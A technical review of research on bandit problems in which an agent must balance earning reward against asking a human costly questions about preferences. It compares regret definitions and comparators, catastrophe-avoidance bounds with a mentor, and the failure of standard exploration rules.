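Suppose an agent is considering a single question about an arm, and 36 steps will remain after the answer. It can learn φ either before or after asking, and for simplicity we assume that learning φ uses no steps and loses no reward. If the agent asks first, the answer brings an average gain of 36 × 0.042 = 1.5, which only just covers the cost of asking. If it learns φ first, it can skip the question whenever φ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, where the gain would be less than that cost, and it comes out 0.375 ahead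 on average.

The advantage is larger when the agent can choose between several arms. With 16 arms, the value of φ farthest from 1/2 is on average 0.47 away from it, and asking about that arm yields a net benefit after about 19 steps. For an arm at the average distance of 0.25, this takes 36 steps.

Knowing φ can also make some questions unnecessary. As θ varies from 0 to 1, an arm's mean reward varies between 1 − φ and φ. An arm with φ between 0.3 and 0.7 can therefore never earn more than 0.7 on average, whatever the human prefers. Once the agent has found an arm that earns 0.7, it has no reason to ask about such arms, which make up 40% of arms under the flat prior.

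But the agent should start asking questions before it knows φ precisely. Until it gets an answer, it earns only 1/2 per step on average, however well it knows the arms. After a single outcome, its mean belief about φ is 1/6 away from 1/2, and a question about that arm makes up for the reward lost by asking in 54 steps. If thousands of steps remain, the agent loses more by delaying the question than by sometimes asking about the wrong arm. Information-directed sampling compares pulls and questions at every step, so it doesn't need a fixed order.

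### Using preferences to direct exploration

The formula is symmetric in φ and θ, so the argument also works in reverse. If the agent knows that θ is close to 1/2, it knows the arm earns about 1/2 whatever the arm produces, so it has little reason to study the arm. This matters most when trying arms is difficult and asking the human is easy.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, study a problem of this kind, in which a decision-maker has to choose a design, such as a car body or a set of rules for ranking recommendations. An experiment reveals several outcomes of a design, but only the decision-maker can judge how good they are as a whole. In pilot studies at Meta, data scientists and engineers took between 8 and 13 seconds on average to say which of two sets of outcomes they preferred. Lin and colleagues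 estimate that 75 such comparisons would take about 15 minutes, whereas the experiments are slow.

An algorithm with no information about preferences can still look for the Pareto front, the set of designs for which improving one outcome means worsening another. The front may be large, and the decision-maker may care about only a small part of it. Lin and colleagues instead estimate the decision-maker's utility from comparisons and choose experiments that are likely to improve on the best design so far. In simulations of car design and other problems, their method found better designs than a standard method for exploring the front. The only method that did better was given the true utility function from the start.

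Even a single answer from the decision-maker late in the search can help. In *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and Montrone, 2021), the decision-maker chooses a favourite from a predicted Pareto front shortly before the search ends, and the algorithm then searches one last time for a design they like better. This produced significantly better designs than those the decision-maker would have chosen from the finished results.

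Lin and colleagues also use what they know about the world to choose their questions. Each question presents two sets of outcomes, which may be hypothetical. A simple approach is to combine values from anywhere in each outcome's full range, but this allows combinations that no design can achieve, such as the lightest possible car with the best possible crash protection. The better approach is to draw a plausible version of the world from current beliefs and consider only outcomes that would be achievable if that version were true.

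From these, the algorithm picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. Lin and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker makes no mistakes and the achievable outcomes are known, no other question would raise the expected utility of the best outcome by more. The same rule did worse when it drew its questions from the box, because too many of them involved impossible outcomes. It did worse even though the box had nearly exact limits, which nobody would know in practice.

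A different approach is to ask the question with the largest information gain about preferences. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) does this while modeling uncertainty about both the outcomes and the preferences. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does the same, but first sorts people into typical patterns of preference. It uses information gain to approximate how much a question improves decisions.

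Information gain can be a poor approximation of an answer's value. In the beta-Bernoulli problem, the first question about an arm gives the same information about θ whether φ is 0.9 or 0.55, but the answer is eight times as valuable in the first case. The approximation improves if the agent considers only questions relevant to outcomes it can achieve. When Lin and colleagues restricted the information-gain rule in this way, it performed only slightly worse than their own rule.

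### One round of questions or several

If each kind of learning helps the other, alternating between them as often as possible seems natural. In *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization With Interactive Preference Learning*, Astudillo and Frazier (2019) ask a preference question after every experiment, although they choose the designs to ask about at random from those already tested. Lin and colleagues tested whether frequent alternation is necessary.

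They began every simulation with 16 or 32 experiments. In one version, the algorithm then went through three rounds, each with 25 comparisons by the decision-maker followed by a new batch of experiments. In the other, the decision-maker made all 75 comparisons right after the initial experiments, and the algorithm then ran the same three batches. They repeated each simulation 30 times, and the decision-maker gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

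For their own method, the best designs from the two versions were about equally good, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Asking later gives the algorithm more information about which outcomes are achievable, but asking everything early lets it use all 75 answers in all three batches. These advantages seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Another method gained a lot from repeated rounds of questions. It predicts directly which designs the decision-maker will prefer, without separate models of outcomes and preferences, and its questions can cover only designs that have already been tested. With a single round of questions, it made little progress after the second batch of experiments. Separate models thus made it easier to ask all the questions at once, because the questions could cover outcomes that had only been predicted.

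This is good evidence that a few switches can be enough, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of learning are independent. Even the single round of questions came after some experiments and guided the later ones. Lin and colleagues also judged each method by the best design it had found by the end, without penalizing it for the comparisons or for poor designs along the way. In a bandit alignment problem, both would count against the agent.

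Freedman and colleagues count the reward earned while learning. On 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, they compared a planning algorithm that can ask a professor at any time with explore-then-exploit agents that stop learning after 50, 100 or 200 steps. The planner earned the most discounted reward. The agents that explored for 100 or 200 steps recommended the best conference about as often as the planner, but they gave up more reward to find it.

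However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds of learning. The planner could choose which professor to ask, but the explore-then-exploit agents estimated relevance only from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01. At the scores in the example, that professor would choose an application paper over a theory paper just 52% of the time. When Freedman and colleagues let the planner decide when to ask but assigned the professor at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from choosing the right professor.

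In *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ungredda and Branke (2023) let their algorithm choose at each step between running an experiment and asking a question, without a schedule. Both draw on a single budget, and each has its own cost. The algorithm estimates how much the best experiment and the best question would each improve its final recommendation, divides each estimate by the corresponding cost, and picks the option with the higher ratio. They report that this balances the two sensibly.

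In the beta-Bernoulli problem, neither the first outcome nor the first answer has any value on its own. The same rule values one observation at a time, so at the start it would give the agent no reason to seek either. The agent would have to consider at least two observations together, which is the simplest case of planning several steps ahead.

### When separate learning is safe

An agent that learns both parameters accurately enough will choose well, regardless of which it learns first. If it knows φ and θ for an arm to within 0.05, its estimate of the arm's mean reward is off by at most 0.1. A hundred pulls and a hundred answers per arm give a standard error of at most 0.05 for each parameter. With 16 arms, the agent must ask 1,600 questions. On average, 640 of them concern arms with φ between 0.3 and 0.7, which can earn at most 0.7. Most of these questions are wasted, because there is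 an 86% chance that at least one arm earns more than that. Whether the waste matters depends on how much reward the agent gives up to ask each question and how many steps remain to use the answers.

The beta-Bernoulli problem has a separate preference parameter for every arm, which makes separate learning look worse than it often is. When many arms share a few outcomes, as in the conference example, most of the human's answers will eventually be useful, so an agent loses little by learning the preferences thoroughly at the start. The answers would still apply if the conferences changed their mix of papers.

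Sometimes the agent needs only one of the two kinds of learning. If it already knows what every arm produces, it only has to learn the preferences. If one arm is better under every preference the human might plausibly have, the agent can find it from outcomes alone. For example, a painkiller that works better than another and has fewer side effects of every kind is the better choice for any patient, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the patient's preferences.

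Learning the two separately is riskiest when there are many possible outcomes but few are achievable. If a person has to state their preferences before any experiment, most of their answers may be about outcomes that never occur. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, 16 or 32 initial experiments were enough to avoid this, but their designs had only five to eight adjustable features. A problem with more features would probably need more experiments before the first question.

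## How to count reward and regret

Whether 1,600 questions about 16 arms are too many depends on how one counts reward and regret. Jeon and Van Roy use the standard definition of regret, with R* for the average reward of the best action. In applying it to this problem, they count rewards the agent never sees, use a comparator that never has to ask questions, and let questions reduce the same total that the arms increase. Other researchers make some of these choices differently, and an agent that looks useless under one way of counting can be the best possible under another.

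### What a blind pull and a question lose

The figures below for the 16-arm beta-Bernoulli problem give a sense of scale. They follow by arithmetic from Jeon and Van Roy's definitions, but Jeon and Van Roy do not report them. If φ is a distance u/2 from 1/2 and θ is a distance v/2 from 1/2, then under the flat priors u and v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The arm's mean reward is 1/2 + uv/2 if φ and θ lie on the same side of 1/2, and 1/2 − uv/2 if they lie on opposite sides. The two cases are equally likely.

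For uv to exceed a number w, u must be above w, and v must be above w/u, which has probability 1 − w/u. Integrating this over u from w to 1 gives 1 − w + w ln w. The probability that an arm's mean reward exceeds 1/2 + w/2 is therefore

(1 − w + w ln w) / 2.

An arm's mean reward exceeds 0.7 (w = 0.4) with probability 0.117, so at least one of 16 arms exceeds 0.7 with probability 1 − 0.883^16 = 0.86. Repeating the calculation for every w and integrating numerically gives an average of 0.804 for the best arm's mean reward.

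A blind pull earns 1/2 on average, about 0.30 less than the best arm. A question earns −1 and so loses about 1.80, as much as six blind pulls. An agent that never asks can do no better than pull blindly, so it loses about 0.30 on every step. An agent that starts with a hundred pulls and a hundred questions for each arm loses 1,600 × 0.304 + 1,600 × 1.804, or about 3,370, before it begins to use what it has learned. Even if it then picked the best arm every time, it would stay behind the agent that never asks until about step 11,100.

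### Rewards the agent never sees

Hidden rewards count because the painkiller program exists for the patient's sake, and the patient's comfort does not depend on what the program can observe. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She may never see the result, but it is still what she wanted. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, likewise note that the usual assumption that rewards are always observable often fails in real problems.

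An agent that never sees its rewards can act only on estimates of them, so one might replace each hidden reward with its expected value given everything the agent has observed. Kosoy shows that this replacement preserves expected utility. Whatever rule the agent follows, the estimates and the true rewards have the same expected total, so a rule that maximises one also maximises the other. But the replacement does not preserve regret, because it changes the comparator's reward.

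Kosoy's example has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of two actions always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one. The agent considers each action equally likely to be the good one, and it never learns which is because all three states look the same to it. Suppose each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. The agent then earns 5 on average, whatever it does. A comparator that knows the good action earns 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9.5, so the agent's regret is 4.5.

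When we count estimated rewards, every step is worth 1/2, even for a comparator that always picks the good action, because the estimate uses only what the agent could observe. The comparator's total falls to 5, and the agent's regret falls to zero. With a general discount factor γ, the comparator's total is 1/2 + γ/(1−γ) in true rewards and 1/(2(1−γ)) in estimated rewards.

Zero regret is a fair measure of the agent's choices, since no agent could have done better, but it doesn't reflect that the agent ends up in the bad state half the time. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to use the true rewards. That analysis needs an extra assumption, because in this example no agent can learn anything and every agent's regret grows in proportion to time. Kosoy therefore assumes that some experiment, possibly one that sacrifices reward, gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average.

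In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent wants to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so ruins the paperclips, so it has to work mostly without looking. Kosoy proves that, under the assumption about experiments and with no irreversible mistakes, average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, up to a logarithmic factor. With 1/(1−γ) as the horizon, total regret grows no faster than the horizon's 2/3 power, up to the same factor.

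Jeon and Van Roy's problem satisfies the assumption. The reward for a pull is the probability that the human's next answer about that arm would match the outcome. If the agent asks after the pull and scores a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the score equals the reward on average. But using estimated rewards here would make the comparator odd. The comparator would have to ask questions whose answers it already knew, because only recorded answers can move the estimates away from 1/2.

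### Whom to compare the agent with

Jeon and Van Roy's comparator is an agent that knows both φ and θ, always picks the best arm and never asks. But their formula for R*, taken literally, treats only θ as known and averages over φ. Since φ is 1/2 on average, every arm would then earn 1/2 whatever the human preferred, and an agent that pulled arms at random would have no regret at any horizon. This must be a slip, because they define the best action in terms of both parameters when they discuss Thompson sampling, and they say that Thompson sampling, which amounts to random pulling in this problem, has linear regret.

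Krueger and colleagues use the same kind of comparator in their bandit with paid feedback. They describe regret as the reward lost because the learner "did not blindly choose the best option in every round". Freedman and colleagues consider this kind of comparator insufficient for the hidden-utility bandit because it ignores the value and cost of queries. They consider the natural comparator to be the best agent that starts with the same beliefs and must also make queries.

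The two comparators differ most over short horizons. Suppose an agent has ten steps and 16 arms. Even if it knew φ exactly, one answer would raise the expected reward of its best-looking arm by at most 1/12 on average. At most nine steps remain after a question, so the answer is worth at most 9/12 = 0.75, which is less than the query cost alone. The best agent that can learn rewards only by asking therefore never asks. A comparator that is all-knowing but earns estimated rewards gains nothing from a question either. After one favourable answer, its estimated reward is at most 2/3 per step, so asking earns it at most 9 × 2/3 − 1 = 5, the same as it would earn without asking.

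| Comparator | Average total in 10 steps | Regret of an agent that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Knows φ and θ | 8.04 | 3.04 |
| Knows φ and θ, but earns estimated rewards | 5.00 | 0 |
| Best agent that must itself ask | 5.00 | 0 |

For a given prior and horizon, the choice of comparator can't change which of two agents is better, because regret is the comparator's total minus the agent's, and the comparator's total is the same for both agents. But the choice does affect whether a result looks good. A regret of 3.04 in ten steps makes an agent look poor, although no better one exists. Freedman and colleagues are right about this, but their stated reason is only partly right. Krueger and colleagues and Jeon and Van Roy do subtract query costs from the agent's total, but their comparator doesn't account for the fact that no agent can avoid all of these costs.

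The drawback of the alternative is that it is usually impossible to compute what the best asking agent would earn. For the bandit with paid feedback and K yes/no arms, Krueger and colleagues estimate that an exact solution over n steps takes computation on the order of n^(2K), which is 10^96 for 16 arms and 1,000 steps. Freedman and colleagues state that their planner's choice approaches the best one as it runs more simulations per decision, but they give no bound for a finite number, and they report the planner's reward instead of its regret. By contrast, the all-knowing comparator's figure of 0.804 per step comes from a short integral.

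The choice of comparator matters less over long horizons. An agent that explores for longer when the horizon is longer can bring its average loss per step towards zero, so the best asking agent also earns close to 0.804 per step. A rule with linear regret against the all-knowing comparator therefore has linear regret against the best asking agent too, and the loss from asking questions can't explain it.

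### One total or two

In their experiments, Jeon and Van Roy subtract 1 from the total reward for each question, as much as the best possible pull adds. They don't justify the size of this penalty. Combining questions and pulls in a single total lets the agent decide when a question is worth asking, but someone has to specify how many units of the patient's comfort a minute of the patient's time is worth.

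In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) count questions and regret separately for this reason. They say the two could be combined, but that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off. Instead, they require both to grow more slowly than the horizon.

The choice between the two approaches makes little difference to growth rates. Suppose an agent asks Q questions, each question adds c to its loss, and the rest of its regret is R. Its total loss is then R + cQ. If R and Q both grow more slowly than T, so does the total for any fixed c. The reverse also holds in Jeon and Van Roy's problem, because the agent loses at least 1 on every question and no pull has a negative expected loss. An agent with an expected regret of 3,000 therefore asks at most 3,000 questions on average.

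At a given horizon, the query cost can matter a great deal. Krueger and colleagues point out that their problem becomes an ordinary bandit when the cost is zero, and that when the cost is very high, it may be best never to query and to pick an arm on prior beliefs alone. In their simulations of 10,000 steps, with query costs of 2 and 50, rules that ignored the cost sometimes did badly. Reymond and colleagues instead give the agent a fixed budget of questions. This avoids setting a query cost, but it gives the agent no reason to ask fewer questions than the budget allows. A fixed budget suits a clinic that has already hired a nurse to interview patients, but it does not help a clinic decide how many hours of interviews to pay for.

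### The average human and the unluckiest one

Jeon and Van Roy average regret over problems drawn from the prior. An agent that pulls arms at random has an average regret of 0.30 per step. If one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other fifteen always gave 0, its average regret would be 15/16, or about 0.94, per step.

The choice between average and worst-case loss also affects whether an agent should ask about a patient's preferences. Suppose one painkiller always makes patients drowsy and another never does, and 95% of patients want to stay alert. Each patient values the preferred outcome at 1 and the other at 0, and answers questions reliably. Asking a question subtracts 1 from the reward and uses up a step that could have earned 1, so an agent that asks at the start loses 2 with every patient. An agent that never asks and always prescribes the second painkiller loses nothing with 95%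 of patients and 1 per step with the rest. Over 30 steps, it loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average, which is less than the agent that asks, but it loses 30 in the worst case.

Averaging uses what the agent knows, whereas a worst-case standard can make it ask about preferences that almost nobody has. But the average is only as good as the prior, and Jeon and Van Roy chose flat, independent priors for simplicity, not from data about people. Averaging also lets one person's gains offset another's losses, which is easier to defend when a single agent makes many small choices for everyone than when it serves one patient.

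An average over few problems is also imprecise. Jeon and Van Roy's experiments average over ten problems drawn from the prior. The mean reward of the best of 16 arms has a standard deviation of 0.09 across problems, so its average over ten problems has a standard error of about 0.03. A rule that fails badly on one problem in twenty would have a 60% chance of failing badly on none of the ten.

### How much the future counts

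A finite loss of reward during learning does not change the long-run average reward, which is the stated goal in a bandit alignment problem. An agent that asks questions for a million steps and then picks the best arm forever has the same long-run average as an agent that finds that arm in a hundred steps. Jeon and Van Roy use regret in their analysis because it distinguishes between the two agents.

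An agent that keeps asking at a steady rate forever scores worse by both standards. Jeon and Van Roy prove that if an agent asks at least once in every τ steps with probability δ or more, its regret over T steps is at least about δT/τ. In this model the human's preferences can't change, so an agent that asks once every 1,000 steps loses about 1,800 in reward per million steps and never reaches the best long-run average. Asking that often would be a reasonable precaution if the preferences could change.

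Discounting has the opposite effect, because it can make never asking the best policy. If γ is 0.9, all the steps after a question count as much as nine undiscounted steps. An answer is then worth at most 9/12 = 0.75, just as it is with ten steps to go, so the best agent never asks. It loses 0.30 per step forever, and its long-run average stays at 1/2. If γ is 0.99, the later steps count as much as 99 undiscounted steps. A first answer about an arm with a known φ of 0.9 is then worth 99 × 0.067 = 6.6, well above the 1.5 that the agent gives up to ask.

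In a comparison over 1,000 steps, Freedman and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so rewards in the second half carry less than 1% of the total weight. They also applied their model to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, in which the arms are vaccines and the "teachers" are tests of differing price and accuracy. An agent that vaccinated a patient at every step without running any tests never identified the best vaccine, but it earned slightly more on average than their planner, probably because it avoided the cost of testing.

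They argue that the planner did better because a trial should both reduce infections while it runs and find the best vaccine, and only the planner did both. But the total they maximise includes no reward for finding the best vaccine. That knowledge would mostly benefit people vaccinated after the trial, whom the total leaves out. Counting them would require a longer horizon or weaker discounting, and testing could then be worthwhile without a second criterion.

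### Mistakes that nobody can make good

All these totals treat losses as interchangeable. An agent that loses 1 today can make up for it by earning 0.01 more on each of the next hundred steps. A bandit always allows this, because the arms stay the same whatever the agent does. Jeon and Van Roy partly motivate their work with "fatal edge cases" that an exploration phase might miss. In their model, however, the worst pull earns 0, the best earns 1, and neither changes the rewards available at later steps.

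In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply payoffs instead of adding them. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. The payoff in each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps.

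An agent can have low regret by the usual standard and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose it makes √T mistakes in T steps, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and is otherwise safe. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes, its average loss per step is 0.0001, and it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Over 1,000,000 steps the average loss is ten times smaller, but the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

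Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, and not just the average per step, to approach zero as the horizon grows. This requirement compares separate runs with different horizons. A risk once taken stays in a run's total, but an agent that expects to run for longer can be more careful from the first step, so that its whole run carries less risk than a shorter run by a less careful agent.

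In one setting, the agent is compared with a human mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees a payoff, because in reality one learns only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. The agent must avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks must approach zero.

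To decide when to ask for advice, the agent needs a way to transfer advice between situations. An assumption called local generalization says that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Using the advice from the similar situation changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally call for the same treatment.

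This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value, because the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the range of situations into sections and randomly makes one of two actions safe in each, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. There are also far fewer sections than steps, so the small risks of wrong guesses accumulate. With L = 1, a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

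The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. The algorithm queries the mentor at random intervals and lowers the weight of each candidate policy that disagrees with the mentor. It also queries the mentor whenever it has not seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar situation. Learning from the random queries limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the additional queries limit how dangerous each departure can be.

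The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms. The 2025 paper has a more general proof with slightly different rates, T^(−1/(2n+2)) for regret and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for questions. With all constants set to 1, a horizon of a million steps gives these values:

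| Numbers describing a situation | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

If ten numbers describe each input, the agent could still ask on more than half of all steps, and an X-ray takes far more than ten numbers to describe. These figures are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

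The guarantee also depends on the mentor. A mentor who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk at each step has a probability of about 0.00005 of getting through 100,000 steps safely. The 2024 paper defines regret as the mentor's probability minus the agent's, so even a reckless agent has almost no regret in this case. Plaut and colleagues reply that it may be better to avoid a dangerous application if no almost perfectly safe mentor is available. The 2025 paper subtracts the logarithms of the probabilities, so regret depends on their ratio. An agent ten times less likely than the mentor to get through safely then has a regret of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, however small both probabilities are.

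An agent has to be useful as well as avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues answered this a year later, for environments where actions change the state of the world and nothing ever resets it. Their example of the difficulty is a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice after trying one.

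Regret also depends on the comparator. Some earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same initial state and chooses its own actions, so the agent's regret includes everything it lost by choosing Hell. Under the same kind of assumptions as before, they prove that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the horizon. The exponent in their regret bound is (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is 3/4 for n = 1 and close to 1 for large n.

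The regret bound in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assumes that there are no traps, states from which the agent can't recover. Without that assumption, one option is to aim for the best average result under the prior and give up any guarantee that the agent will learn. The other is to let the agent delegate some decisions to an advisor who knows where the traps are. Kosoy had already proved a sublinear regret bound for an agent that delegates to an advisor, in a model where only the advisor sees the reward.

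All of this help requires the human to know more than Jeon and Van Roy assume. In their setting, the human needs to know only their own preferences, while a mentor has to know enough about the world to tell which actions are safe.

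## Why standard exploration rules fail here

In the beta-Bernoulli problem, an agent has to ask enough questions to tell the arms apart and then stop asking. Agents that use greedy choice, Thompson sampling or optimism never ask any. An agent that explores at random at a constant rate, or asks at fixed intervals, never stops. Explore-then-exploit does stop, but Jeon and Van Roy state that its regret is also linear. That result depends on the exploration phase having the same length whatever the horizon, and an agent that knows its horizon can do much better. Jeon and Van Roy explain their results on these rules briefly and give formal proofs only for information-directed sampling. One of the unproved lemmas is wrong, but the theorem that relies on it still holds.

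### Rules that never ask

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Asking a question has an expected reward of −1, and pulling any arm starts with an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent pulls an arm. Observing outcomes alone leaves every estimate at 1/2, so the arms stay tied no matter how long the agent runs.

Jeon and Van Roy describe a different failure, in which a greedy agent keeps choosing the actions it already knows about. That can happen here only if the agent starts with some answers. Suppose it starts with one answer about each arm, all saying that the human prefers outcome 1. It pulls an arm and moves on if the outcome is 0. If the outcome is 1, its estimate of the arm's expected reward rises above 1/2, and it stays as long as outcome 1 remains more common than outcome 0. Because its estimate for every untried arm is still 1/2,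 it may stay permanently on an arm with φ = 0.55, where it expects a reward of only 0.517 per step.

A question earns −1 and no arm earns less than 0, so a question is never the best action, and Thompson sampling asks with probability zero. This part of Jeon and Van Roy's Lemma 4 is correct. The other part is that the agent picks all arms with equal probability at every step. This is true with two arms, because each arm's mean reward is as likely to lie a given distance above 1/2 as that far below it, so neither arm is more likely to be the better one.

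The lemma fails with three arms. Suppose the outcomes have shown that φ is close to 1 for arm 1 and close to 1/2 for arms 2 and 3. Arm 1's mean reward is then close to θ₁, which is equally likely to be above or below 1/2, while arms 2 and 3 earn about 1/2 whatever the human prefers. Arm 1 is therefore best with probability about 1/2, and each of the others with probability about 1/4. Thompson sampling picks the arms with these probabilities, but under the lemma, each probability would be 1/3.

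The mistake does not affect Theorem 5, in which Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling has linear regret. An agent that never asks the human has an expected reward of exactly 1/2 whichever arm it picks. Favouring arms with extreme values of φ makes the reward more variable without raising its average. With 16 arms, the agent's expected regret is about 0.30 per step, the same as if it picked arms at random.

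When the agent has useful prior knowledge, Thompson sampling can do worse than greedy choice. In the earlier example where 95% of patients want to stay alert, a greedy agent always prescribes the painkiller that never causes drowsiness and loses 0.05 per step on average. Thompson sampling prescribes the other drug, which always causes drowsiness, on 5% of steps. That drug is wrong for 95% of patients, and the usual one is wrong for the other 5%, so the agent loses 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 per step on average. In an ordinary bandit, the occasional prescriptions would serve as exploration because the agent would see how much the patient liked the drug. Here it sees only that the patient became drowsy, which it already knew would happen. For bandits where the agent can pay to see the reward, Krueger and colleagues conclude that it should try an arm it believes to be inferior only if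 it also pays for that feedback.

Optimism fails for a similar reason. The agent knows that asking a question gives a reward of −1, so optimism doesn't raise that value. Every arm has a higher upper bound, so the agent never asks. Jeon and Van Roy mention this in a sentence but do not analyse what the agent does instead. If it treats every value of θ as plausible, an arm's highest plausible mean reward is the larger of φ and 1 − φ. Once it knows φ, it picks the arm whose φ is farthest from 1/2. With 16 arms, that arm's upper bound is about 0.97 on average.

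Unlike in an ordinary bandit, pulling a low-reward arm more often doesn't lower its bound. The agent only becomes more certain of φ, so the bound stays at 0.97 even if the human dislikes what the arm produces and the true mean reward is 0.03. The agent then keeps pulling one of the worst arms for the rest of the run.

The same failure occurs with other reward functions. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, explain it for agents that must give up some reward to observe their rewards. Both rules choose a possible version of the world, either an optimistic one or one drawn at random, and then act as well as possible in that version. An agent that treats this version as true has nothing to learn from observing rewards, so it never gives up reward to see them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must push a button, and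 lose some reward by doing so, before it can learn about the rewards. Pushing the button is never the best action in itself, so an optimistic agent never pushes it.

In Russo and Van Roy's example of an extra arm that reveals the winner, both rules could still find the winner by trying the other arms one at a time. That isn't possible in the beta-Bernoulli problem, because no number of pulls can provide the information that an answer gives.

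A simple fix is to let these rules choose the arm and decide separately when to pay for feedback. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*. Their agent runs Thompson sampling or an optimistic rule, pays to see the reward on each of the first n steps, and then stops paying. If the chosen rule has regret of at most K√n over n steps when it sees every reward, and each observation costs c, they set n = (TK/2c)^(2/3) for a run of T steps. With K and c both equal to 1, the agent pays for about 290 observations in 10,000 steps and 6,300 in a million. They also assume that the average loss per step is no higher after the payments stop than before. The agent in a bandit alignment problem would also have to choose what to ask, but it could still separate its decisions about feedback from its choice of arm.

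### Rules that never stop asking

An agent that sometimes picks an action at random will sometimes ask questions for no reason. In Lemma 2, Jeon and Van Roy consider agents that give every action at least a fixed probability ε at every step. Such an agent learns both φ and θ to any desired accuracy, but it keeps asking questions, so its regret grows linearly.

In the 16-arm problem, half of the 32 actions are questions, so an agent that picks a random action on 10% of steps asks a question on 5% of steps and loses about 1.80 each time. On another 5% of steps it pulls a random arm and loses about 0.30. Even if it picks the best arm on all remaining steps, it loses 0.105 per step on average, or about 105,000 in a million steps. By then it has asked about 50,000 questions, more than 3,000 about each arm. Reducing the random share to 1% divides the long-run loss by ten but slows early learning,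 and the loss still grows in proportion to time.

Learning the values of actions by trial and error would not correct this. Schulze and Evans point out that an action's long-run value is always lower when the agent accepts a penalty to see the reward than when it doesn't, so an agent that learns this way learns to avoid looking. Seeing the reward improves later decisions, but a value attached to the action alone doesn't include that benefit.

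Asking at fixed intervals has the same effect as constant random exploration. Lemma 1 gives the earlier bound of about δT/τ, where τ is the length of the interval and δ is the probability of asking within it. The bound holds because later pulls cannot recover the reward lost by asking.

Jeon and Van Roy describe current methods for aligning AI systems as gathering human feedback first and then using it without further exploration. A natural way to learn what the first round missed is to repeat the whole process periodically, but they call this highly suboptimal. Their lemma supports that claim only if the rounds continue at a constant rate. An agent that doubled the gap between questions each time would ask about 20 questions in a million steps, and its total query cost would grow only like log T.

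An agent that asks less often over time can end up asking too little. Krueger and colleagues simulate an agent that asks with probability 1/t at step t. On average it asks about 10 questions in 10,000 steps and 14 in a million, which is less than one per arm when there are 16 arms. The rate of asking needs to fall over time, but not so fast that the agent's estimates of θ hardly improve.

### Exploring for a fixed time

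Jeon and Van Roy's explore-then-exploit agent has two phases. For the first τ steps it takes the action with the largest expected information gain about φ and θ, and afterwards it is greedy for reward. Observations of the same parameter become less informative as they accumulate. After m − 2 observations, the next one yields between 1/(4m) and 1/(2m) nats. The agent therefore tends to take the action it has taken least often, which divides its time almost equally among the 16 arms and 16 questions. An exploration phase of 3,200 steps produces about 100 pulls and 100 answers for each arm, and one of 16,000 steps produces about 500 of each. Jeon and Van Roy use these two lengths as baselines in their experiments.

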